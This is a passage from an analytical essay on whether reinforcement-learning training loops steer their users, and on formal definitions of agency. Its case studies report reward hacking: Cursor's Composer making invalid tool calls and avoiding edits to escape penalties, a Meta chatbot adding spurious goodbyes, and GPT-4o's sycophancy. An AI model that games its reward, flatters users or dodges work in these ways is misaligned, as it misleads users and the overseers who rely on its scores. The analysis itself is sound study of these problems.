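To separate these explanations, Luo and colleagues split viewing into what the recommender offered and how much of it people played. The offers shifted towards categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment. The share of games, for example, rose by about 3.9%. People also played more of what they were offered, but this increase was spread across nearly all categories and did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an interest the recommender had underestimated, and that it adjusted. *Influence of Recommender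 Systems on Users* (2024) makes the related point that feedback can bias recommendations even if users' preferences never change.

The recommender ranked videos by predicted reactions to each one, such as viewing time, likes and shares. Staff had imposed the boost, so nothing suggests that the recommender ranked reminders higher for their effect on later use. The lasting increase looks like a side effect of the staff's decision, which the recommender then adapted to.

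Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the celebrities strengthened people's attachment to the platform in general. The control group may also have received altered recommendations, because the recommender pools data from all users, and this would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. But Luo and colleagues note that the effect is unusually large for a campaign that altered at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, which is a good reason to replicate the study.

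### Learning from programmers at work

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on the reactions of real users while they work. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the method, which uses a policy gradient. The training is on-policy, with people in the environment, because Cursor deploys each new version to users to collect data for the next step. Deploying a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

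In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code, but it still covers a short stretch of work.

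The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if the model had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion, programmers accepted about as many as before. Most of the improvement would then have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which doesn't require the programmers to have changed.

Programmers could still come to trust Tab more and accept suggestions with less scrutiny. If p rose from 20% to 30% in some situations as a result, the learner would start making suggestions there. It would be responding to this greater trust, as the simplified reward gives a suggestion no credit for making the programmer more trusting next week.

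Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, which keeps the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy". Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

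Training also reinforced behaviour that exploited gaps in the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, valid calls often led to a negative reward that invalid calls avoided, so training made invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

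These episodes are evidence of steering in a live system, because Composer's behaviour moved towards whatever the scoring favoured and, by Cursor's account, changed when the scoring did. But Composer learned to influence which of its actions got a bad score, and neither episode shows that it changed programmers' preferences or habits. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often as tasks get longer, which would give Composer more time in which it could affect a user before the reward arrives.

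### Hearts and thumbs

A chatbot can be trained on users' reactions without interacting with users during training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples from past use to predict the reaction, then used its predictions to train the chatbot alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot learned from its own new answers, but the reward model scored them, so no user could change in response to the policy during training.

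Each reward covered a single response. In a later test with real users, a moderate weight on the predicted reaction raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a higher weight raised it by 28%. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. With the higher weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

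This shows that training can produce more of a credited reaction, and that the model can pick up a habit that merely accompanies that reaction. It does not show a lasting change in users. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to remain users in the second week, but this correlation may arise because happier users do both. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also trains on old conversations, using each user's follow-up message to judge the previous answer, so the recorded users never interact with the model they help to train.

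The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 seems to have been similar at the training stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The reinforcement learning used the model's own new answers, so it may have been on-policy. However, OpenAI describes no step in which live users scored each new version between updates. OpenAI believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

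People also chose which version to release, using a measure that covered more than one response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to flatter users, but the company released it because of these measurements.

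This selection resembles the month-long test of the flattering chatbot, because a version could win by making people more attached to it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes a study in which, after chatbots endorsed people's behaviour, those people trusted them more and said they would be more likely to ask them for advice again. But users may have returned to HH because they liked it from the start. The published evidence shows that OpenAI favoured a version people came back to, but not that this version changed them.

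In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help, because people may regret advice that pleased them at the time. It would also mean that OpenAI's measurements captured lasting changes in users. A few months later, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks, among other things, whether users return daily, weekly and monthly. If the company selects model versions on these measures, it will favour any that make users dependent as well as any that are more useful.

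### What would show that a loop steers its users

An A/B test alone can't distinguish a better product from one that has changed its users. To find out, a company could switch both groups to the same version afterwards and check whether they still behave differently. The sleep-reminder experiment came close to this, but the recommender had learned different things about the two groups, so their feeds still differed after the campaign. A stricter test would show both groups the same videos.

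Google has studied lasting changes in users of its search engine. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) discusses how people become more or less inclined to click on adverts. The paper it summarizes, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the change depends on the quality of the adverts people have already seen or clicked, and used short-term measurements to predict the long-term effect. A company that used such a prediction as a reward could train a policy to cultivate its users even with a short credit horizon, although the updates would respond to the predicted effect, not the real one.

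Evidence that users had changed would not show whether the training loop steered the change or only caused it. Suppose a chatbot's training credits each conversation with the same user's ratings over the following month. A second training run could instead use the later ratings of a randomly chosen other user. Users could change in both runs, and both chatbots could adapt to them, but only the first run would link an answer to its later effect on the person who received it. If only the first chatbot learned to flatter new users who preferred plain answers, its updates would have favoured flattery because of how flattery changed users.

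Engineers could run the same test on simulated users by changing how the users' tastes develop. If users grew tired of flattery instead of fond of it, a loop that steers their tastes should stop flattering new users. A learner that credits only the immediate reaction would treat new users the same way in both cases, as long as their first reactions were the same. The accounts of the Cursor, Meta and OpenAI systems include no comparison of either kind.

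## Whether the training loop meets definitions of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The test for steering is a loose version of this definition. One use of the test is to change how users' tastes develop and check whether a chatbot changes with them. The full definition also requires that the system adapts because of what its actions bring about, and it comes with an experimental procedure for checking this.

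### A mouse on ice

In the full version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Since the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3.

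Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in such a model into two kinds. Object-level variables describe which way the mouse heads in a single trial, where it lands and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind these events: how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on each side, and the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese by hand in one trial changes only an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. If the ice permanently becomes so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times out of four, a mechanism variable has changed. Heading left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, and a mouse with enough trials will learn to head left.

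The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism of the ice. To find out why, the experimenter can stop the decision from having any effect, for example by making the mouse land on a random side whichever way it heads. If the decision rule still responded to where the cheese usually is, the mouse would not be responding in order to get the cheese. A similar intervention shows that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. If the cheese were equally likely to be wherever the mouse landed, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

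Kenton and colleagues conclude that, by this definition, the reinforcement-learning training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not. Most policies would adapt to a changed environment only if developers retrained them in it. Some frozen policies may be exceptions, because they can adapt to what they observe. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

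An appendix to the paper derives the mechanism variables for a bandit, which is on-policy training with one-step episodes. The policy in the second round depends on the action and reward in the first. If the record of the first round is left out, then in the model the policy depends directly on the rule that generates rewards, and it is the learner that creates this dependence.

### An actor that never consults the world

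Neither the frozen policy nor the learner passes the test alone. A change in the world doesn't alter the frozen policy. It changes the batches the learner receives, but not how the learner processes them. Only the two together act differently in response.

Kenton and colleagues use actor-critic methods as an example of how analysing the parts separately can mislead. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its objective is to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. The actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest prediction. That action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

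Neither the actor's objective nor the critic's is to make the actual reward high. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent, and the actor as part of its surroundings, would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues, who credit Paul Christiano with raising this problem, consider that conclusion plainly wrong. Their procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents. If actions start to affect the state differently, the actor adapts, but only because the critic's predictions change. In a coarser model that treats the actor and critic as one agent, that agent has an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

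Something could steer the room even though the learner only adjusts numbers and the policy only maps images to actions. A deflationary reading of on-policy training that rules this out on those grounds is mistaken in a similar way.

### Swapping the rewards

A policy with two actions is enough to run the test with exact numbers. Action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Suppose the learner follows the exact gradient in continuous time at rate 1, so that θ also changes at the rate p(1 − p). Each small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

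dp/dt = (p(1 − p))²

Training raises p to 0.99, and then the rewards swap, so that B earns 1 and A earns 0. If the developers have already frozen the policy, it continues to choose A 99% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 0.99 to 0.01 for good. If training continues, the slope changes sign and p falls. The time it takes to return to even odds is

1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of A at the moment of the swap. For p = 0.99 this is about 108 units of time, where one unit corresponds roughly to one update with a step size of 1. After another 108 units, the policy chooses B 99% of the time. The training loop passes the test, but a policy that explores less takes longer to change:

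| Probability of A at the swap | Time to return to even odds | Chance that 100 episodes include B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 108 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 10% |

The last column applies to a learner that works from samples. After the swap, only B earns a reward, so without a baseline the parameters change only when a batch includes B. At 0.999, about nine batches in ten would leave the policy unchanged.

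The delay does not matter under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which applies to the decision rule after learning has settled. Strictly, that requires infinitely many trials. But a loop that begins with p at 0.999999 would need about a million units of time to adapt. If its developers can run only a thousand updates, they will hardly be able to tell it from a frozen policy. For a real training run, how quickly the loop adapts is more informative than whether it eventually would.

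The cuts from the mouse example also work on the training loop. Suppose each action opens a different door, and the reward depends on which door opens. If someone rewires the doors, training reverses the policy, just as it did when the rewards were swapped. If the score no longer depends on the doors, rewiring them makes no difference. Opening a door is therefore a means to an end, which is the part of the score within the credit horizon.

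A process can adapt to changes in its effects without adapting well. Retraining on a coin that responds to predictions leads to a different prediction when the coin becomes more responsive, but not to the one with the lowest loss. The informal definition would count this process as an agent too. Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best choice available to it when they prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals. Without that assumption, passing the test shows that a system responds to its effects on the world, but whether the response raises reward must be checked separately. In the two-action example, expected reward recovers from 0.01 to 0.99.

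### Judging by behaviour alone

Before the swap, a frozen policy with p at 0.99 behaves almost exactly like one whose training continues from the same point. A criterion based only on behaviour in unchanging conditions will therefore classify them the same way.

The best-known criterion of this kind is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, that the intentional stance is appropriate where it is useful. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas the physical stance uses the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold,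 start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Their other example is a frozen policy. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, included a policy network that could play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The frozen rubbish robot can likewise be described as "it wants to put wrappers in the bin". That description will still predict the robot's behaviour after the person at the button starts rewarding the crate, while "it wants reward" will not. For the training loop, "it will come to do whatever earns reward" is the better long-run prediction. The learner alone is more like the thermostat, because its update formula is already a short description.

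Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that it mostly takes the best actions for that goal. Let d and a be the probabilities that the two families of description give to the observed actions, averaged over the rules or goals in each family. With even prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

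a/(a + d)

One experiment compared agent and device descriptions of an object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the object's goal was to reach one of the balloons, while in the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and the cell ahead. When the object went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, counted as a device.

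One path headed towards one balloon but ended at another. When each agent could have only a single goal, the comparison strongly favored the device description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, it favored the agent description by an even larger margin. The interpretation of a record of the training loop before and after the reward swap also depends on which goals the observer considers. An observer whose list includes "choose A" and "choose B" would see the loop change its goal, while one whose list includes "earn reward" would see it keep the same goal in a changed world.

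Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this test. In very simple settings there is nothing to compress, because "always choose A" is as short as "choose what earns reward". The test also depends only on what a system actually does, so a system that succeeds by accident can count as an agent, as with the rock that blocks a pipe. Both objections apply to the two-action policy, where the difference between the frozen policy and the loop appears only after the swap.

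MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from a possible goal, such as getting the cheese. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess would. For one choice among n options, the score is the average of

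ln π*(a|s) − ln(1/n)

where π* is the best predictor. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The two terms are −0.50 and −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

With reward as the goal, the two-action policy scores about 0.64 at p = 0.99. After the swap, the frozen policy still scores 0.64, although it now earns almost nothing. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure gives the same score to a policy that reliably minimizes a goal as to one that reliably maximizes it, and they suggest adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance. The loop's score falls to 0, the lowest possible, when the policy reaches even odds halfway through adapting, and then rises back to 0.64. The measure describes how closely a policy's current choices relate to a goal, so a policy that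 is still changing can score low.

It also gives little evidence about whether a trained policy aims at reward or at the task. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. If the robot's actions affect the button only through where the wrapper lands, its behaviour looks at least as strongly aimed at the wrapper's position as at the button.

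Easy goals also provide weaker evidence. In a grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to three. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because more policies could do well.

### Returning to course after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. The system must include both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

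One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A building site is a physical example. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and the house still ends up matching the plan.

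The training loop behaves like an optimizing system with respect to its policy. If an engineer edits the parameter so that p drops from 0.99 to 0.3, further training raises p again, whereas a frozen policy keeps the edit. But a frozen policy can also be part of an optimizing system. If someone nudges the wrapper while the rubbish robot is reaching for it, the robot may correct its reach and still bring the wrapper to the bin. The robot and the room are then robust to changes in the wrapper's position, but not to changes in the robot's parameters. The learner alone isn't an optimizing system, because whatever it moves towards a target is outside it.

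Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a different target. The loop and the frozen robot differ greatly in this respect. The person at the button can redirect the loop from the bin to the crate just by pressing at a different moment. To redirect the frozen robot, someone would have to change its network or show it something that changes its behaviour.

This definition requires much less than agency. Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns after a push. Flint also counts a growing tree, although no part of the tree is clearly doing the optimizing. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the ball, because the ball would settle somewhere else in a reshaped valley whether or not its position had any further effects. The training loop's response to the swap does depend on the actions' effects,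 because the average update would be zero if neither action affected the reward.

### Goals that fit anything

A sceptic can object that such tests are easy to pass, because any process can be described as having a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives some deliberately silly examples. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. The paper also cites a basic result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. The result is that a reward function that is 0 everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

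MacDermott and colleagues encounter a version of this problem. If the choice of goals is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

The objection works against anyone who infers a goal merely because a description fits. Attributing a goal to the rock leads to no prediction that physics wouldn't have made. The claim that the training loop steers towards credited reward can be tested by changing the reward and seeing what happens. That claim is false of the frozen policy, and the broader claim that a loop steers towards all the reward it could get is false of the greenhouse learner that credits only the same day's loss.

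The on-policy loop can respond to a change in what actions lead to, whereas a learner that fits a model to a fixed set of recordings can't, because it takes no actions. The description "the learner moves parameters uphill" fits both, so it misses this difference by leaving out how updates depend on the results of the policy's actions. A related objection is that this description already covers everything that happens, which is true in the sense that an account of a mouse's nerve cells would cover everything the mouse does.

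### A learner without beliefs

The learner doesn't represent wrappers, bins or what will happen next, and some definitions of agency require such representations. A demanding example is in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is partly hidden. Biehl and Virgo call a system an agent if we can interpret its internal states as beliefs about a POMDP's hidden state. The system must update these beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires when new input arrives, and it must take the best actions given those beliefs.

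The two-action loop does not naturally fit this description. If θ were a belief about which action gives more reward, choosing the apparently worse action 1% of the time would usually not be optimal. Nothing makes the updates follow Bayes' rule, either. A dual controller, which acts on explicit beliefs, would fit much better. Someone who reserves "agent" for such systems can reasonably say that the loop is not one.

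Meeting Biehl and Virgo's definition would not settle whether the loop steers its environment. The definition depends only on whether a machine's internal workings make sense as reasoning, so a machine can qualify even if its picture of its surroundings is completely wrong. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing a hidden state, although that influence exists only in the interpretation. The causal test differs because it concerns whether a system's behaviour depends on its effects. Biehl and Virgo do not argue that every agent must have beliefs and goals, and their definition excludes approximate reasoning.

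The loop's lack of beliefs does limit how it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell people about a change in the consequences of their actions. Someone who had been choosing A could hear about the swap and choose B next time. To adapt, the loop has to choose B by chance and receive the reward, which is why it needs 1,013 units of time when it starts at 0.999.

### Choosing the frame

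For Abel and colleagues, whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes. They start from four widely used conditions for agency and argue that each one requires such a choice. Applied to the rubbish robot, the choices look like this:

| Condition | What the observer chooses | The rubbish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary lies | Around the network, around the training loop, or around the loop and the person at the button |
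| Source of action: the system produces its own actions | Which causes to include | A model of one episode traces actions to the network; a model of training also traces them to the learner |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | What counts as meaningfully having a goal | A wrapper in the bin, a press of the button, or neither |
| Adaptivity: the system adjusts what it does in the light of its goal | Which changes in behaviour count | Different reactions to different images, or a different reaction to the same image |

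The last row makes it hard to separate the frozen policy from the training loop. The frozen policy is a fixed rule from images to actions, but the loop, with its random draws included, is also a fixed rule, from its whole history of images, actions and rewards to the next action. If being a fixed rule means the frozen policy doesn't adapt, then the loop doesn't adapt either. The loop looks adaptive only if we compare its reactions to the same image at different times.

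The choice of boundary can change the answer in practice too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. They point out that engineers usually fit such a model to data about past users. If recommendations began to change opinions in a different way, the data would change, and so would the model fitted to it and then the recommender trained on that model. The training loop can't respond to how people's opinions actually change while the user model is fixed, but a larger system that includes the engineers' refitting can.

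Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the reading makes the thermometer the goal. Similarly, a model of the rubbish robot that leaves out the button would give the loop the goal of getting wrappers into the bin.

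Some answers are still better than others, even though they depend on a frame of reference. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but it has a correct value relative to the ground. If the frame includes the policy, the button and the updates, whether the policy changes after the rewards swap is a matter of fact. Observers have no reason to disagree about how long the policy takes to return to even odds, though they may differ on whether to call this the adaptation of an agent or a change made to a network by its surroundings.

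Some definitions are also too permissive to help. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a system is an agent if and only if its observations influence it and it influences its later observations. The frozen robot qualifies, because it reacts to images and its movements change the next image. The training loop qualifies too. But the paper also shows that agent and environment are formally symmetric, so exchanging the labels "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. The room is therefore also an agent by this definition, because the robot's actions influence the room and the room influences what the robot does next.

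### What counts as a policy

MacDermott and colleagues object more specifically that the causal definition gives no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse that sees the cheese has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent if the analyst labels the cheese's location and the mouse's behaviour as mechanisms, but finds none if the analyst labels nothing as a mechanism.

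Whether the frozen robot passes the test also depends on what we label as part of the mechanism. Suppose a sign in the room shows whether wrappers earn reward in the bin or in the crate that day, and the robot learned during training to follow the sign. The robot passes if the sign counts as part of the mechanism, because it then adapts to a change in the world. If the sign counts only as something the camera sees, the robot is carrying out a fixed rule.

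Ryan Carey, a co-author of the work on path-specific objectives, raised a similar doubt in a comment on a summary that Kenton and colleagues posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of its influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers, and thought the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

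Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, agreed that the method depends on how the variables are divided, but pointed to the bandit derivation as a natural way to divide them. When a situation repeats, whatever persists across the repetitions is a mechanism, and whatever happens within one repetition is object-level. This answers Carey better for a training loop than for an ant. In software, the policy is a set of numbers that stays the same while the robot collects a batch, then changes at a known moment. The batch of scored trajectories is also a record of what the policy's actions led to. The robot with the sign remains a hard case, because the sign could change every episode or stay the same for a year.

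Everitt answered that in another world evolution would have given people other reflexes, so he attributed a spinal reflex to an "agentic decision by evolution". A thermostat likewise inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted these with what he called proper agents, which are agentic in themselves. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He called his thoughts on this half-developed.

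On this view, a frozen policy gets its agency from the training loop. The robot can bin wrappers because the loop responded to reward, and it keeps that skill after the loop stops responding. The loop has a better claim to agency of its own, because it can switch from the bin to the crate without anyone redesigning it. But it also depends on engineers, who decided which signal would count as reward. If the button broke and every episode scored 0, the updates would stop. The loop would not look for another signal, so the engineers would have to notice the problem and fix the button.

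## Policies that go on learning after their parameters are frozen

When the rewards for actions A and B swapped, the frozen policy kept choosing A because it had no record of the rewards that followed its choices. A policy that remembers its recent actions and rewards could do better. Training could teach it a rule such as "if A stops producing rewards, try B", and the rule would keep working after the updates stopped.

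### Training a network to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next and so act as a memory. In one experiment, the network chose repeatedly between the two arms (actions) of a bandit problem. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs were its last action, the resulting reward and the number of the current pull. After 100 pulls, the researchers cleared the activations and drew new probabilities for both arms.

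A model-free learner adjusted the parameters over 20,000 of these episodes. A fixed preference for one arm did not help, because each arm was better in half the episodes. The network could earn more only by using early results in an episode to guide later choices.

Wang and colleagues then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network new bandits. It still learned which arm was better, and lost less reward while learning than two standard algorithms for the problem, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the optimal method, the Gittins index. The researchers averaged these results over the best five of 100 training configurations, which they picked using separate episodes. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance.

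Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) developed the same idea independently in *RL²*. A "slow" learner changes the network's parameters, while a "fast" one runs in its activations. The network keeps its memory through several episodes of one task, and the slow learner credits each action with reward from the whole series. In a maze, for example, time spent finding the target in one episode can get credit for the short route taken in the next. On bandit problems with ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the index. The same network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the slow learner and not from the size of its memory.

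### An arm that stops paying

Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, and before each pull there is a 2% chance that they swap. The left arm has been paying well. A network that has learned the best rule will act as if there is about a 3% chance that the right arm is now better. A failure is four times as likely from the bad arm as from the good one, so each failure on the left multiplies the odds that the right arm is better by four. After one failure, and allowing for another possible swap before the next pull, the chance is 11%. After two failures it is 35%, and after three it is 67%. Both arms are equally informative, so the best rule is to pull whichever is more likely to be good, and the network switches after the third failure without any change to its parameters.

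The memoryless policy adapts much more slowly. If it chooses left 99% of the time when the arms swap, it needs about 180 updates to return to even odds, following the exact gradient with a step size of 1. At 100 pulls per update, that is roughly 18,000 pulls. The recurrent network adapts faster, but it first had to learn how to learn. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 20,000 episodes, a total of two million pulls.

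How fast the memory adapts also depends on which changes occurred in training. Suppose the arms never swapped within a training episode, and the network learned the best rule for that setting. After 50 pulls of the good arm, it would have received about 40 rewards and 10 failures. If the arms then swapped, failures would outnumber rewards by only 0.6 per pull on average, so the network would need about 50 more pulls to cancel the excess of 30 rewards.

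Wang and colleagues also trained a network on arms whose reward probabilities jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others. The frozen network gave more weight to recent results when the jumps were frequent. It beat UCB, Thompson sampling and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate.

Other kinds of training may not produce such reliable switching. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on two arms that gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time, with the rates swapped after 50 pulls. Centaur's training data included a similar task, but its shift to the newly better arm was weak and varied widely, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

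### Gwern's argument

The writer Gwern disputes Turner's claim with an example like the swapped arms. Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradients, but Gwern points out that such a method can train a network that itself runs a model-based learning algorithm. In Gwern's view, the memoryless policy fits Turner's description because it keeps choosing the arm that training reinforced, but reward is the recurrent policy's optimization target because that policy infers that a swap has occurred and changes its choice to get more reward.

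This defeats one argument on Turner's side. Mikulik reasoned that a policy can't pursue reward because it has no direct access to reward, but here the last reward is one of the policy's inputs. Wang and colleagues also found some evidence that model-free training can produce something like planning. In one of their tasks, there were two actions and two places. Each action usually led to a different place, but a quarter of the time it led to the other one. When the network found reward after taking the rare route, it tended to switch to the action that usually led to that place. A learner that only repeated rewarded actions would have stayed with the first action. The researchers caution that other interpretations are possible. For example, the routes never changed, so the network could have learned a fixed rule linking each place to an action.

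Switching arms is weaker evidence that the network seeks reward. Gwern notes that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, it could be replaced by a very simple rule that keeps the current arm if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches. Such a rule responds to reward, but saying that it aims at reward would be as odd as saying that a thermostat aims at a sensor reading. Gwern also expects that a network with an input showing which arm gives reward would learn to use that input and switch without a single failed pull. The policy would then treat past rewards as one clue among several.

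In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the trained network used a low reward from one arm to find the best arm. One of eleven arms gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave a small reward that revealed where the 5 was. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The informative arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. The network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm for the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the other arms one at a time would have averaged 11. But a policy that sought the highest total reward would have made the same pulls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network was seeking reward or only using it as a clue.

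The rewards that a policy sees can also differ from the ones that train it. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on bandits, with each arm's average payout in the prompt. In one version, training ignored the payouts and gave a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as the UCB algorithm. The model still learned to find arms with high payouts. The payouts were evidence about which arm would match UCB's choice. But UCB favours arms with high payouts, so training did reinforce acting as if payouts mattered.

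### Separating evidence from a goal

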